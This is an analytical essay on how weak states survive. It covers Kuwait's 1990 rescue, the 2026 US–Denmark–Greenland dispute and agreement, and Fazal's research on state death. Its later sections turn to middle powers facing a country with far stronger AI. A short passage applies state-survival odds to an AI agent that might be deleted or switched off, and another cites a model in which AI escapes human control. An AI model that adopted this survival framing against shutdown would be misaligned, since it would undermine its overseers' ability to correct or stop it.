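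Iceland now depends on more partners. Since 2008 NATO members have taken turns sending fighter jets, and American patrol aircraft have returned to Keflavík as Russian submarines have become more active. Iceland also has access to the European Union's single market, in exchange for adopting many EU laws it has no vote on. Joining the EU would give it a vote and a second promise of help against attack, but it would have to share control of its fisheries, and the EU has nothing like the American navy. The government that took office in December 2024 promised a referendum on whether to reopen membership talks. An army would be a poor substitute for these partners, because even if one Icelander in a hundred served full-time, about 4,000 soldiers would have to defend an island larger than Portugal.

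### Why other countries rescued Kuwait

In 1990 no outside power had a treaty obligation to defend Kuwait. Britain had protected it until its independence in 1961, and sent troops that summer when Iraq claimed the territory. In July 1990 Iraqi forces gathered on the border again. Iraq owed Kuwait billions of dollars from its war with Iran, and its president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil. The American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that the United States took no position on border disputes between Arab states.

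Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, controlled the country within about two days and declared it part of Iraq on 8 August. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion the day it began and imposed a trade embargo on 6 August. In November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition of more than 30 countries bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Kuwait's government returned, but Iraqi troops had killed hundreds of Kuwaitis and set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

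Oil made Kuwait important to countries that had no treaty with it. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and Iraqi troops were now on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had roughly another quarter. The violation was also unusually clear and hard to dispute, because Saddam had annexed an entire UN member, which has almost never happened since 1945. Many small states had reason to worry about the precedent.

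The great powers were also on good terms that year. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but it wanted better relations with the West and voted to authorise force, while China abstained instead of using its veto. Iraq was also beatable. It had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, and the desert left its tanks exposed to air attack. The coalition had bases in Saudi Arabia and, because Saddam did not attack them, several months to prepare.

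The rescue was cheap for the United States, at least in money. Other countries paid about 54 billion of the roughly 61 billion dollars it cost, and most of the 54 billion came from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

Even in these conditions, American support was not assured. The Senate authorised the war by 52 votes to 47, so three senators could have reversed the result, although President George Bush said he didn't need their approval. Ukraine's case in 2022 was almost as clear as Kuwait's, but Russia had nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, and no coalition sent troops to fight for Ukraine.

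The rescue restored Kuwait, but the prospect of it had not deterred the attack. If Saddam had foreseen the response, he might have stayed out, or seized only an oilfield and two islands near the border that he wanted. A small seizure would probably have been harder to reverse, since fewer governments would have gone to war over it. After 1991 Kuwait signed a defence agreement with the United States and hosted thousands of American troops, so a future attacker would have less reason to doubt that help would come.

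### The Greenland dispute

Denmark had been a loyal ally. CFR's *Why Greenland Matters* reports that Denmark sent more than 18,000 soldiers to Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and suffered one of the coalition's highest casualty rates per head. Denmark had also given the United States wide military access to Greenland. The United States recognised Danish sovereignty over the island in a 1941 agreement, quoted in SOF News' *Greenland*, and a 1951 agreement allowed it to build and run bases there. During the Cold War, the United States had 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel in Greenland. It now has one base, Pituffik, with about 150 personnel, according to *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky* (Barsoe and Jeppesen, 2026).

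President Donald Trump has wanted to acquire Greenland since at least 2019. In January 2025, shortly before his second term began, he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it. Vice President JD Vance visited Pituffik that March and accused Denmark of neglecting the island's security. Denmark and Greenland replied that Greenland was not for sale, and Denmark announced large increases in Arctic defence spending.

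The threats became more serious in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said using the military was "always an option". The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover would end NATO. Denmark and several other European countries then sent troops to Greenland, officially for exercises. In *Trump ends the Greenland crisis he created. For now*, Boot (2026) regards the exercises as a cover story. On 17 January Trump threatened eight of these countries, including Denmark, with tariffs of 10%, rising to 25% in June, until they accepted an American purchase of Greenland.

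Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he ruled out using force. After meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs and announced the outline of a deal. Denmark replied that Greenland's sovereignty was a "clear red line" and that NATO could not negotiate for it, according to The Journal's *Vague details emerge of Trump's Greenland 'deal'*.

Reports differ on what the United States wanted next. Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) discusses reports that the United States would own the land under its bases, as Britain does in Cyprus. Arab News' *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defense pact* (2026) cites a source close to the talks who said that nobody had discussed this. Since 2004 the United States had been obliged to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making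 significant changes to its forces on the island. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) reports that the United States now wanted no limits on its military presence.

Officials from the three governments negotiated quietly for months. In July Trump renewed his demand for control of Greenland at a NATO summit in Ankara, even though the allies had offered billions of dollars in arms deals to placate him, according to The Arctic Institute's *Inuit Sovereignty and the Future of the International Order* (2026). The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to 'own' Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026) reports that the diplomats waited for the right moment to show him their text. Trump announced a deal on 18 September and signed it with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers four days later.

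Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland's Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that the deal takes effect once the United States receives a diplomatic note confirming the approvals.

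The table compares the new terms with the old ones, drawing on ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) and McFaul's *Trump's 'Historic' Greenland Deal Is Old Wine in New Bottles* (2026).

| | Earlier agreements | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Danish | Danish, with Greenland's right to self-determination |
| American bases | Allowed in agreed areas | Pituffik can expand, Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig can reopen, and either side can propose more |
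| Forces from outside NATO | No explicit ban | Banned unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Foreign investment | No restriction | Limits on investors from most countries outside the EU and NATO in sensitive sectors |
| Duration | As long as NATO exists | No end date |
| If Greenland becomes independent | No provision | It stays in NATO and takes over Denmark's obligations |

Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, considers the investment clause perhaps the largest concession and most of the rest minor changes. Svendsen (2026), in *Trump's Greenland Deal*, agrees that the United States could have made most of its gains without threats.

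The clause on independence may matter more to Greenlanders than either analysis suggests. An independent Greenland could not choose neutrality without breaking the agreement. Rasmussen and Jacobsen (2026) report in *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump* that the main pro-independence party, Naleraq, complained that Greenland would gain nothing economically from the deal.

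The three governments may also disagree about new bases. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official text, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, gives a joint committee 90 days to agree on the details of a proposed base. If the committee fails, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, but the clause does not specify what happens if they also disagree. *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026), from The Dispute Index, reports that a senior American official has said Denmark and Greenland would be consulted about new bases but would not have to approve them.

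Trump has not clearly given up his original aim of acquiring Greenland. At the signing, he did not answer questions about whether he had now ruled it out (Amiri and Keaten, 2026, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*).

### What stopped the United States

Denmark and the few European soldiers in Greenland could not have defended it against an American attack. NATO was not much help as a military alliance either, because it acts by consensus and the United States could have blocked any response. The United States could also have vetoed any Security Council action like the one that helped Kuwait.

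Denmark's allies helped by widening the dispute. Their troops made it likely that Europeans from several countries would be among the first casualties in any attack. Trump's tariff threat then turned a dispute with a country of 6 million people into one with most of western Europe. The EU considered retaliatory tariffs on 93 billion euros' worth of American goods, and some European leaders suggested reconsidering whether to host American bases.

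The S&P 500 share index fell by about 2% on 20 January, the first day of American trading after the tariff threat, though a sharp fall in Japanese government bonds also unsettled investors that day. Trump told the audience in Davos that the stock market had dipped because of "Iceland", apparently meaning Greenland. Shares recovered after his speech (Verbruggen, 2026, *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*). The effect of markets is also hard to separate from that of alliances, since investors feared a trade war partly because Europe was backing Denmark.

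American politics was another obstacle. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to prohibit military action against NATO members, and Denmark had considerable support in the American armed forces, according to RUSI's *Not for Sale*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, only 17% of Americans approved of the effort to acquire Greenland. Congress did not pass the bill during the crisis, but Trump had reason to expect opposition at home if he used force.

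These pressures all peaked in the same week, so nobody can say with confidence which of them changed Trump's mind. Together they probably explain why he dropped the threats of force and tariffs in January. They explain less about the terms he accepted in September, long after the tariff threat had gone. Denmark and Greenland had refused throughout to give up sovereignty, but they could offer almost everything else because the United States already had most of it under the 1951 agreement. In the bargaining model, this made the prize small, since annexation would have added little to American security. It would also have lost the United States much of its alliance with Europe.

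### Why a protector can coerce its client

A force that can keep Russia out of Greenland could also take Greenland from Denmark. The protector can also threaten to leave, which may frighten a client more than a threat of attack it doesn't quite believe. Protection makes the client more dependent over time. David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) found that states under American protection spend a smaller share of their income on defence than others do. Denmark's main fighter aircraft, the F-35, needs American parts and software updates.

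An example with invented numbers shows how much a protector can demand. Suppose a small state expects to lose 30 units of wealth to outside threats if it stands alone, but only 5 if a strong power protects it. It would then pay up to 25 for protection. If a group of other friends could cut the loss to 15 at no charge, the strong power could demand at most 10.

Now suppose the strong power threatens to take 20 units for itself if the client turns to those friends, and the client sees a 50% chance that it will do so. Turning to them now means an expected loss of 15 + 10 = 25, so the client will pay the strong power up to 20 to stay. A believable threat therefore raises the price of protection. Other partners lower it, and Denmark looked for some. In February 2026 it signed a defence cooperation agreement with Canada, Greenland and the Faroe Islands (*Denmark Signs Defense Cooperation Agreement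 with Canada, Greenland*, 2026).

### What might restrain a protector

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explains why a state that has just won a great war might limit its own power. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they may resist it or keep their distance. If it joins institutions that require it to consult them and follow agreed rules, it gives up some freedom but gains their willing cooperation and an order that may outlast its lead. Ikenberry thinks democracies can do this more credibly, because other governments can see how they make decisions and can lobby the people involved. Small states can also use institutions to restrain a stronger state. Thorhallsson cites Peter Katzenstein's argument that small European countries joined the EU partly to restrain Germany.

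Lake treats the relationship more like a contract. The dominant state supplies order and security, and its clients accept its authority over some of their affairs. This authority lasts only while they regard it as legitimate, so a protector that abuses one client risks losing the cooperation of all of them. Suppose that seizing territory from one client is worth 10 units to the protector, but 30 other clients each respond by reducing their cooperation by half a unit. The protector loses 15 units of cooperation, so the seizure leaves it 5 units worse off.

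Randall Schweller, reviewing Ikenberry's book in 2001, doubted that institutions can hold a dominant power to its promises when it really wants to break them. The same doubt applies to any promise of restraint by a country far ahead in AI. The Greenland dispute lends Schweller some support. The United States had recognised Danish sovereignty in 1941 and promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to settle disputes peacefully, but neither commitment stopped Trump from threatening force. The new agreement didn't need the Senate's approval, so it binds a future president less than a law would. Congress did pass a law in 2023 that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of either the Senate or Congress as a whole.

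Lake's mechanism, the threat that clients will withdraw their cooperation, worked better, though it worked slowly and harmed both sides. Stephen Pomper of the International Crisis Group told Verbruggen that he expects European governments to hold the alliance together while preparing to rely less on Washington. But a leader who puts little value on allies' cooperation, or who will have left office before it declines, has less reason to fear losing it. The threat is also weak when clients have no other protector to turn to. European governments were slow to confront Trump over Greenland partly because they still needed American help for Ukraine.

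## How often weak states have survived since 1816

A few well-known cases can't show how often weak states survive. *State Death in the International System* (2004), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, was the first systematic study of the question and covered recognised states since 1816. Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state.

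By this definition Czechoslovakia died in 1939 and the three Baltic states in 1940. Finland survived, because neither losing land nor informally adapting foreign policy to suit a powerful neighbour counts as death. Tlaxcala would count as dead under Spanish rule, although it kept some of its privileges for three centuries.

### What Fazal found

Fazal used event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. For each year of a state's existence, the researcher records whether it was a buffer state, how powerful it was, whether it had allies and whether it died. The analysis estimates how each factor affects a surviving state's chance of dying in a given year. It also includes states that still exist, using data from every year they have survived.

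Suppose that buffer states have existed for a combined 1,000 years and 10 have died, while other states have existed for a combined 4,000 years and 20 have died. The yearly risk of death is 1% for buffers and 0.5% for the rest. Buffers might also be weaker, so the analysis compares them with other states of similar power.

Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, and that power had only a tenuous relationship with survival. She also found that violent state death, through conquest or occupation, almost stopped after 1945.

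The result about power is plausible because strong states get into bigger wars, and a state's total power is a poor guide to whether it can hold off the particular neighbour that wants its land. Germany and Japan were among the strongest states in the world in 1940, and both were under foreign occupation five years later, while Sweden and Switzerland have survived since 1816. There are also few state deaths to study, so an analysis could easily miss a moderate benefit from power.

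### Why buffer states die

A buffer state can be useful to both its neighbours because it keeps their armies apart. Fazal argues that it is still in danger because neither rival can credibly promise to leave it alone. Each fears the other will take it and gain a strategic advantage.

Suppose that a rival holding the buffer gains 10 while the other loses 10, and that a rival loses 4 by moving in to take it. If both move in, they divide the buffer, so neither gains an advantage but each still loses 4. The table shows the results for rival A.

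| | B stays out | B moves in |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0 | −10 |
| A moves in | 6 | −4 |

A does better by moving in, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both move in and end up with −4, although both would have preferred that neither move in. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between them in this way from 1772 to 1795.

If taking the buffer state involves losses of 12 instead of 4, each rival does better by staying out, whatever the other does. The buffer state can raise those losses by arming itself, or an outsider can raise them, as Britain did for Belgium in 1870 by promising to fight whichever side invaded. In *State Death*, Fazal (2008) treats such cases as rare exceptions, in which something limits the neighbours' resources or changes their incentives.

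Buffers may also die because their neighbours claim their land. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that being in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested both ideas in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book *How States Die*. He found strong evidence that being a buffer endangers a state, but no evidence that territorial disputes do.

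### Death rates and restoration

From 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared about every three years, according to Fazal, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as it has now. The average state therefore had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year, or about 22% over 50 years.

The world has had very roughly 150 states on average since 1945. At the old rate, about 60 states would have disappeared by now. Violent deaths since then include South Vietnam in 1975 and, because occupation can count as state death, Afghanistan and Iraq after the American invasions. Kuwait, which Iraq held for seven months, makes four. Four deaths in 80 years is a yearly risk of about 0.03% per state, or one fifteenth of the old rate. The old rate includes some peaceful mergers, but the drop would still be large even if the list of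 recent deaths were much longer.

About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of their return. Czechoslovakia came back after six years and the Baltic states after about fifty. Poland, which died before 1816, was restored after 123 years.

### The states missing from the count

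Fazal's 2004 study drew on the list of states kept by the Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on war. To be on the list before 1920, a state needed at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. This rule excluded most of Africa and Asia.

The list also probably made survival look easier than it was, because it tended to leave out the states in most danger. Fazal found that African and Asian countries that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted their embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered both. For her book, Fazal added omitted states that had treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, as she explains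 in *State Membership in the International System*.

Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths dropped the requirement for European recognition. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) identified 363 states. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and identified 482. A state also had to govern its own population, and its sovereignty had to be uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant powers. The 1820 figure for their wider count comes from *Before Colonization*, a review of their 2025 book in Asian Review of Books.

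| List | Minimum population | States at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 500,000 | 23 (1820) |
| Griffiths and Butcher, first version | 100,000 | 134 (1816) |
| Butcher and Griffiths, wider count | 10,000 | About 219 (1820) |

Nearly all the states missing from the standard list died. The second version of the dataset added 120 states, and all of them had ended by 1944. Sixteen were small German states, most of which joined larger neighbours or the federation that became Germany. Most of the others were in Africa and Asia, where European empires were expanding. Griffiths writes in *Colonization* (2025) that this may be the "largest state extinction event in history".

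The wider count and the standard list converge around the First World War, when the standard list had fewer than 50 members. A fall from 219 states to 50 in 94 years is a net loss of about 1.6% a year, three times the rate from Fazal's figures. The net figure understates the number of state deaths because new states were also forming.

It is harder to decide when these states died than when European states did. Butcher and Griffiths (2025) find in *Before Colonization* that most of them ruled through vassals, local leaders who kept a good deal of autonomy. Borders were vague, and two rulers could have authority over the same place. Depending on their definitions, researchers might count a small kingdom that paid tribute to a larger one as either a protected state or a dead one.

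Lemke's count includes what he calls territorial contenders, such as Somaliland and some rebel groups, which control territory but are not recognised as states. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), he finds that death became less likely after 1945, but only for these contenders. He finds no such decline for recognised states in the developing world, which suggests that the improvement Fazal measured depends heavily on richer countries.

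But Lemke's definition of state death is much broader than Fazal's. It includes Somalia's collapse in 1991, when no foreign state took over its foreign policy, and cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex, asks whether other changes of regime should then count too. Lemke's result is therefore compatible with the claim that conquest became rare, but it shows that a state safe from conquest can still collapse.

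### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's main explanation is the norm against conquest, the shared expectation that states will not take each other's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the idea at the end of the First World War, and governments wrote it into the League of Nations Covenant and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. The norm did not stop Germany, Italy or Japan from conquering other states. In 1945 the United States helped put it into the UN Charter. The United States was by far the strongest of the victors, so it had the means to enforce the norm.

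The norm protects borders better than it protects governments. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier regime but annexed no territory. Secure borders can also help bad rulers. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out.

The change has other plausible causes. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized. American power may have mattered more than the norm it supported. All of this happened at about the same time, so comparing the years before and after 1945 can't separate the causes.

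*Holding the World Together* (Schultz 2025) cites Dan Altman's finding in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that later conquests have more often involved small, peripheral places such as islands. This pattern is closer to what we would expect from attackers that mainly fear a large war and so take only what nobody will fight over. A norm against taking land, by contrast, should protect an island as firmly as a whole country.

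Other evidence suggests that the United States does not deserve all the credit. Latin American states had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, and Schultz notes that none of those settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. African governments agreed to keep their colonial borders because changing one would have encouraged claims against many others.

*Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues) emphasises nationalism. Nationalism helped to unite Italy and Germany in the nineteenth century, when the number of states in Europe fell from about sixty to about twenty. It then helped to break up empires in the twentieth, when the average state halved in size. Nationalism explains why there are so many small states better than it explains why their neighbours leave them alone, although populations that resist foreign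 rule do make conquest harder.

Fear of a large war probably explains much of the fall in conquest. The norm against conquest also makes an attack riskier, because it gives other countries a shared reason to punish it. Without that reason, a coalition to liberate Kuwait would have been harder to assemble.

### Is the norm weakening?

In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) argues that the norm against conquest is weakening, and that small seizures may damage it more than attempts to take a whole country. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 met a much weaker response than its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 met hardly any. If attackers learn that modest gains go unpunished, they may try for more. Fazal expects buffer states to be especially vulnerable, and says Mongolia, Nepal and Bhutan could be among those at risk.

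Fazal also takes the excuses that governments make as evidence that the norm survives. Vladimir Putin says that Ukraine is not a real state, and Rwanda's president denies that his country is involved in the fighting in eastern Congo. Leaders who no longer cared about the norm would not need these excuses. Fazal thinks the norm will disappear if leaders stop making them.

Schultz is less worried about a general collapse. He estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, have a current dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past twenty years. New disputes become very rare after twenty years of peace, because both sides come to depend on knowing where the border is.

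These views are compatible. A weaker norm would be most dangerous for places that another government already claims, such as Taiwan or western Guyana, and might change little for a country whose neighbours want nothing from it.

### What the rates mean for other agents

Before 1945, the yearly risk of death was about 0.5% for recognised states and well above 1% for the wider group. It has been far lower since. To estimate its own chances, an agent would first have to decide which group it belongs to. An AI that no government recognises as having any right to exist looks more like the kingdoms missing from the Correlates of War list than like a recognised state such as Belgium.

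Restoration may not carry over to AI agents either. Poland could return after 123 years because there were still Poles who wanted it back. If someone deletes an AI and all its copies, there may be nobody left with a reason to restore it. A conqueror also has to govern people who can resist for decades, while an AI's enemy might only have to switch it off.

The norm against conquest depends on many states having similar fears. Kenya and Argentina condemned the invasion of Ukraine, although neither was in danger from Russia. An agent with no peers could not expect such support unless stronger actors had their own reasons to give it.

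A bounded-goal agent also wants something other than survival in Fazal's sense. An agent that needed only a small, steady supply of resources might accept Tlaxcala's position, which counts as death under Fazal's definition. Finland's survival would not help an agent whose only valued possession was in Viipuri, which Finland lost.

Small yearly risks also add up if the agent wants its goal to last. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 1%. At 0.03% it is about 74%, but two centuries of records can't show which rate would apply for that long.

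## Weaker states facing a country with far stronger AI

Small states, including Finland and Switzerland, have often survived partly because the power they feared had other strong enemies. A country whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might eventually have no such enemies. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy.

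Much of the debate is about middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have advanced economies but don't build the most capable AI. None of them could defeat the United States or China alone.

### The 2025 model of an AI race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives a bleak account of weaker states' prospects. It assumes that governments fail to agree to prevent dangerous AI development, and that AI systems take over the work that most limits the pace of AI research. How fast a country's AI improves then depends mainly on how good its best AI already is at research, so the leader pulls further ahead. The model also assumes that the leader can turn its lead into overwhelming military power.

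Superpowers that expect all this will race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The model has three possible outcomes:

- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.
- Powerful AI escapes human control, with results that could include human extinction.

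A middle power can do little to prevent any of these. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply chips or chipmaking equipment that AI developers need, and they could slow the race by refusing to sell. But the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but a superpower might well doubt the threat, because AI progress has no clear threshold that would trigger a strike and a country can't apply a nuclear strike in small steps.

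The remaining option, the paper's "Vassal's Wager", is to back one superpower and hope it wins. For this to work, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's independence. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the wager would have only a 24% chance of success.

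A weaker ally would have no recourse if a patron with a decisive strategic advantage broke its word. The patron would not need the ally's soldiers, factories or goodwill, and no other power could protect the ally. Tlaxcala stopped being essential to Spain once the two had won their war, but Spain later needed Tlaxcalan settlers. Denmark could resist American demands for Greenland partly because the United States still had something to lose in Europe.

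The model's predictions are less definite if AI progress stalls before AI can decide a war between superpowers. Middle powers could still lose influence as foreign companies automate their economies, and new weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence.

### Could the lead keep widening?

A country might also get far ahead without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explains how in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and its growth may speed up as its economy gets bigger.

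Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. The larger starts at 20% a year and the smaller at 10%. After four years the larger is six times the size of the smaller, and just before the end of the fifth year it is about fifty times as large.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single large economy would. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States has about a quarter, although Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half.

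Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and German factories, for example, would use them to build better robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard to keep its technology from spreading.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some simulations, the follower caught up through copying or because the leader could not invest its gains quickly. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even if AI did not speed up its own development, because the leader learned from using AI widely and reinvested the profits. The follower's countermeasures worked much better while the gap was small. The model leaves out loss of control and assumes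 that AI can fully replace human labour, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not which is more likely.

Even a country that produced 99% of the world's output might not be able to impose its will on a state with nuclear weapons, because it would first have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that this will be possible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also cites nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. The step from better AI to overwhelming military power is probably the weakest part of the 2025 model.

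### What growth does to the bargain

A widening lead in AI can cause a war before any country dominates, even if the lead would never have become decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to this period and predicts that commitment problems will be a major source of danger.

Suppose a country has a 40% chance of winning a war against its rival now but correctly expects that chance to be 1% from the next period on. The stake is again worth 1 per period, and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so holding the stake forever is worth 10. Fighting would reduce the country's payoff by 0.5 and its rival's by 0.1.

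1. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5.
2. If the country keeps the peace, the most it can have in the current period is the whole stake, which is worth 1.
3. In the next period the rival could get 0.99 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.8 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. This leaves at most 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 for the country.
4. That 0.2 is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.18 = 1.18.

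The country does better to attack, even if its rival offers it the whole stake for one period. The rival would rather make that offer than fight, because giving up the current period and taking nearly everything afterwards would get it 0.9 × 9.8 = 8.82, compared with 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9 from a war now. It could prevent the war by also promising the country about 28% of the stake in every later period, but from the next period on it would gain by breaking any promise above 2%.

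Now suppose the country's chance of winning has already fallen to 5%. Fighting is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 = 0. Peace can't be worth less than that, even if the country ends up with nothing, so it has no reason to attack. The threshold is a 16.8% chance of winning, where fighting is worth 1.18.

The danger of an early strike therefore comes while the declining side still has a fair chance of winning. In an AI race, that side is likely to be a superpower. Most middle powers are already in the 5% position, so the leader has little to fear from them and little reason to offer them concessions.

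The state that is falling behind also has to see the other's lead coming. IAPS expects that China would have time to notice and respond to a lead built over months or years, but might not if the breakthrough were sudden. Similarly, an attack is more likely in the 2025 model if AI progress is predictable or the leader fails to hide it.

A war cost of 0.5 is very low for nuclear powers. If war cost the falling side 3, fighting would be worth only 1, and a peaceful bargain would be possible. The example therefore fits limited sabotage of data centres better than all-out war, although a government that starts with sabotage can't be sure the conflict will stay limited.

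### Staying useful to the leader

Middle powers can gain little leverage by threatening to strike first, so they need other kinds. Because the United States needs allies to compete with China, Forethought's essay on middle powers advises these countries to help the United States in return for continued access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

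Weaker states could make their access to American AI harder to withdraw by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and becoming major customers. They could also build factories, robots and power supplies, which become more valuable as AI improves. But if the United States still refused them access, they would need an alternative, and the only other supplier of frontier AI is China. The essay therefore recommends being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

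Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published in *Asterisk*, that foreign access to American AI is already insecure. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to its Claude Mythos model. The group initially included no foreign firms or governments, and the American government intervened when Anthropic planned to expand it. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic, the government used export controls that temporarily cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5. A delay of a few months can matter a lot in fields such as cybersecurity, where a defence must be able to stop the best attacker.

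Leicht thinks it would be a mistake for a country to respond by trying to become self-sufficient in AI. Its companies would have to use worse AI than their foreign competitors, so they too would need protection, and the government would end up sheltering much of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned to world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. A second-best AI industry would also give a country little to offer the leading country.

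The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* likewise questions whether AI sovereignty, a nation's control over its own AI, is realistic for middle powers. They could pool their resources, and Leicht has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, though he doubts that they will.

Leicht recommends offering American companies sites, electricity and money for data centres in exchange for access. A company that broke such a deal would lose computing power it had already paid for. Leicht also recommends that countries specialise in things AI will still need, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, German and Japanese manufacturing, or India's production of medicines. Leicht concedes that none of these positions will last for ever, but they would bring in money a country could use to find its next one.

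Leicht and Forethought both advise middle powers to stay close to the United States, but Leicht accepts deep dependence on American technology, while Forethought wants them to have a credible threat to change sides. That threat might secure better terms, but it could also convince the United States to replace its allies' factories sooner. In the 2025 model, that replacement takes only a few years anyway. If that is right, either strategy would provide only temporary security.

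Forethought also proposes a way for the allies to protect their access to AI after their goods stop mattering. Late in the race, they could demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off. In the earlier example, suppose that this kill switch raised the damage a future war would do to the rival from 0.1 to 3. The rival could then get only 0.99 × 10 − 3 = 6.9 by fighting, which leaves up to 3.1 for the weaker side. Peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 3.79 to the weaker side, more than the 3.5 it would get from fighting now.

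A bargain would then be possible, but only if the switch still worked once the rival had much better AI. The United States would also have to accept a serious vulnerability, and it would probably agree only while it still badly needed its allies.

### Demanding a pause

If the United States seems to be heading for total dominance, Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. In the bargaining example, a pause would keep the weaker side's chance of winning at 40%, removing its reason to strike early. Forethought expects the United States to refuse if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low. A pause also only postpones the problem, because somebody will eventually build superintelligence.

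Many people think a superpower would be foolish to pause, because its rival would carry on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

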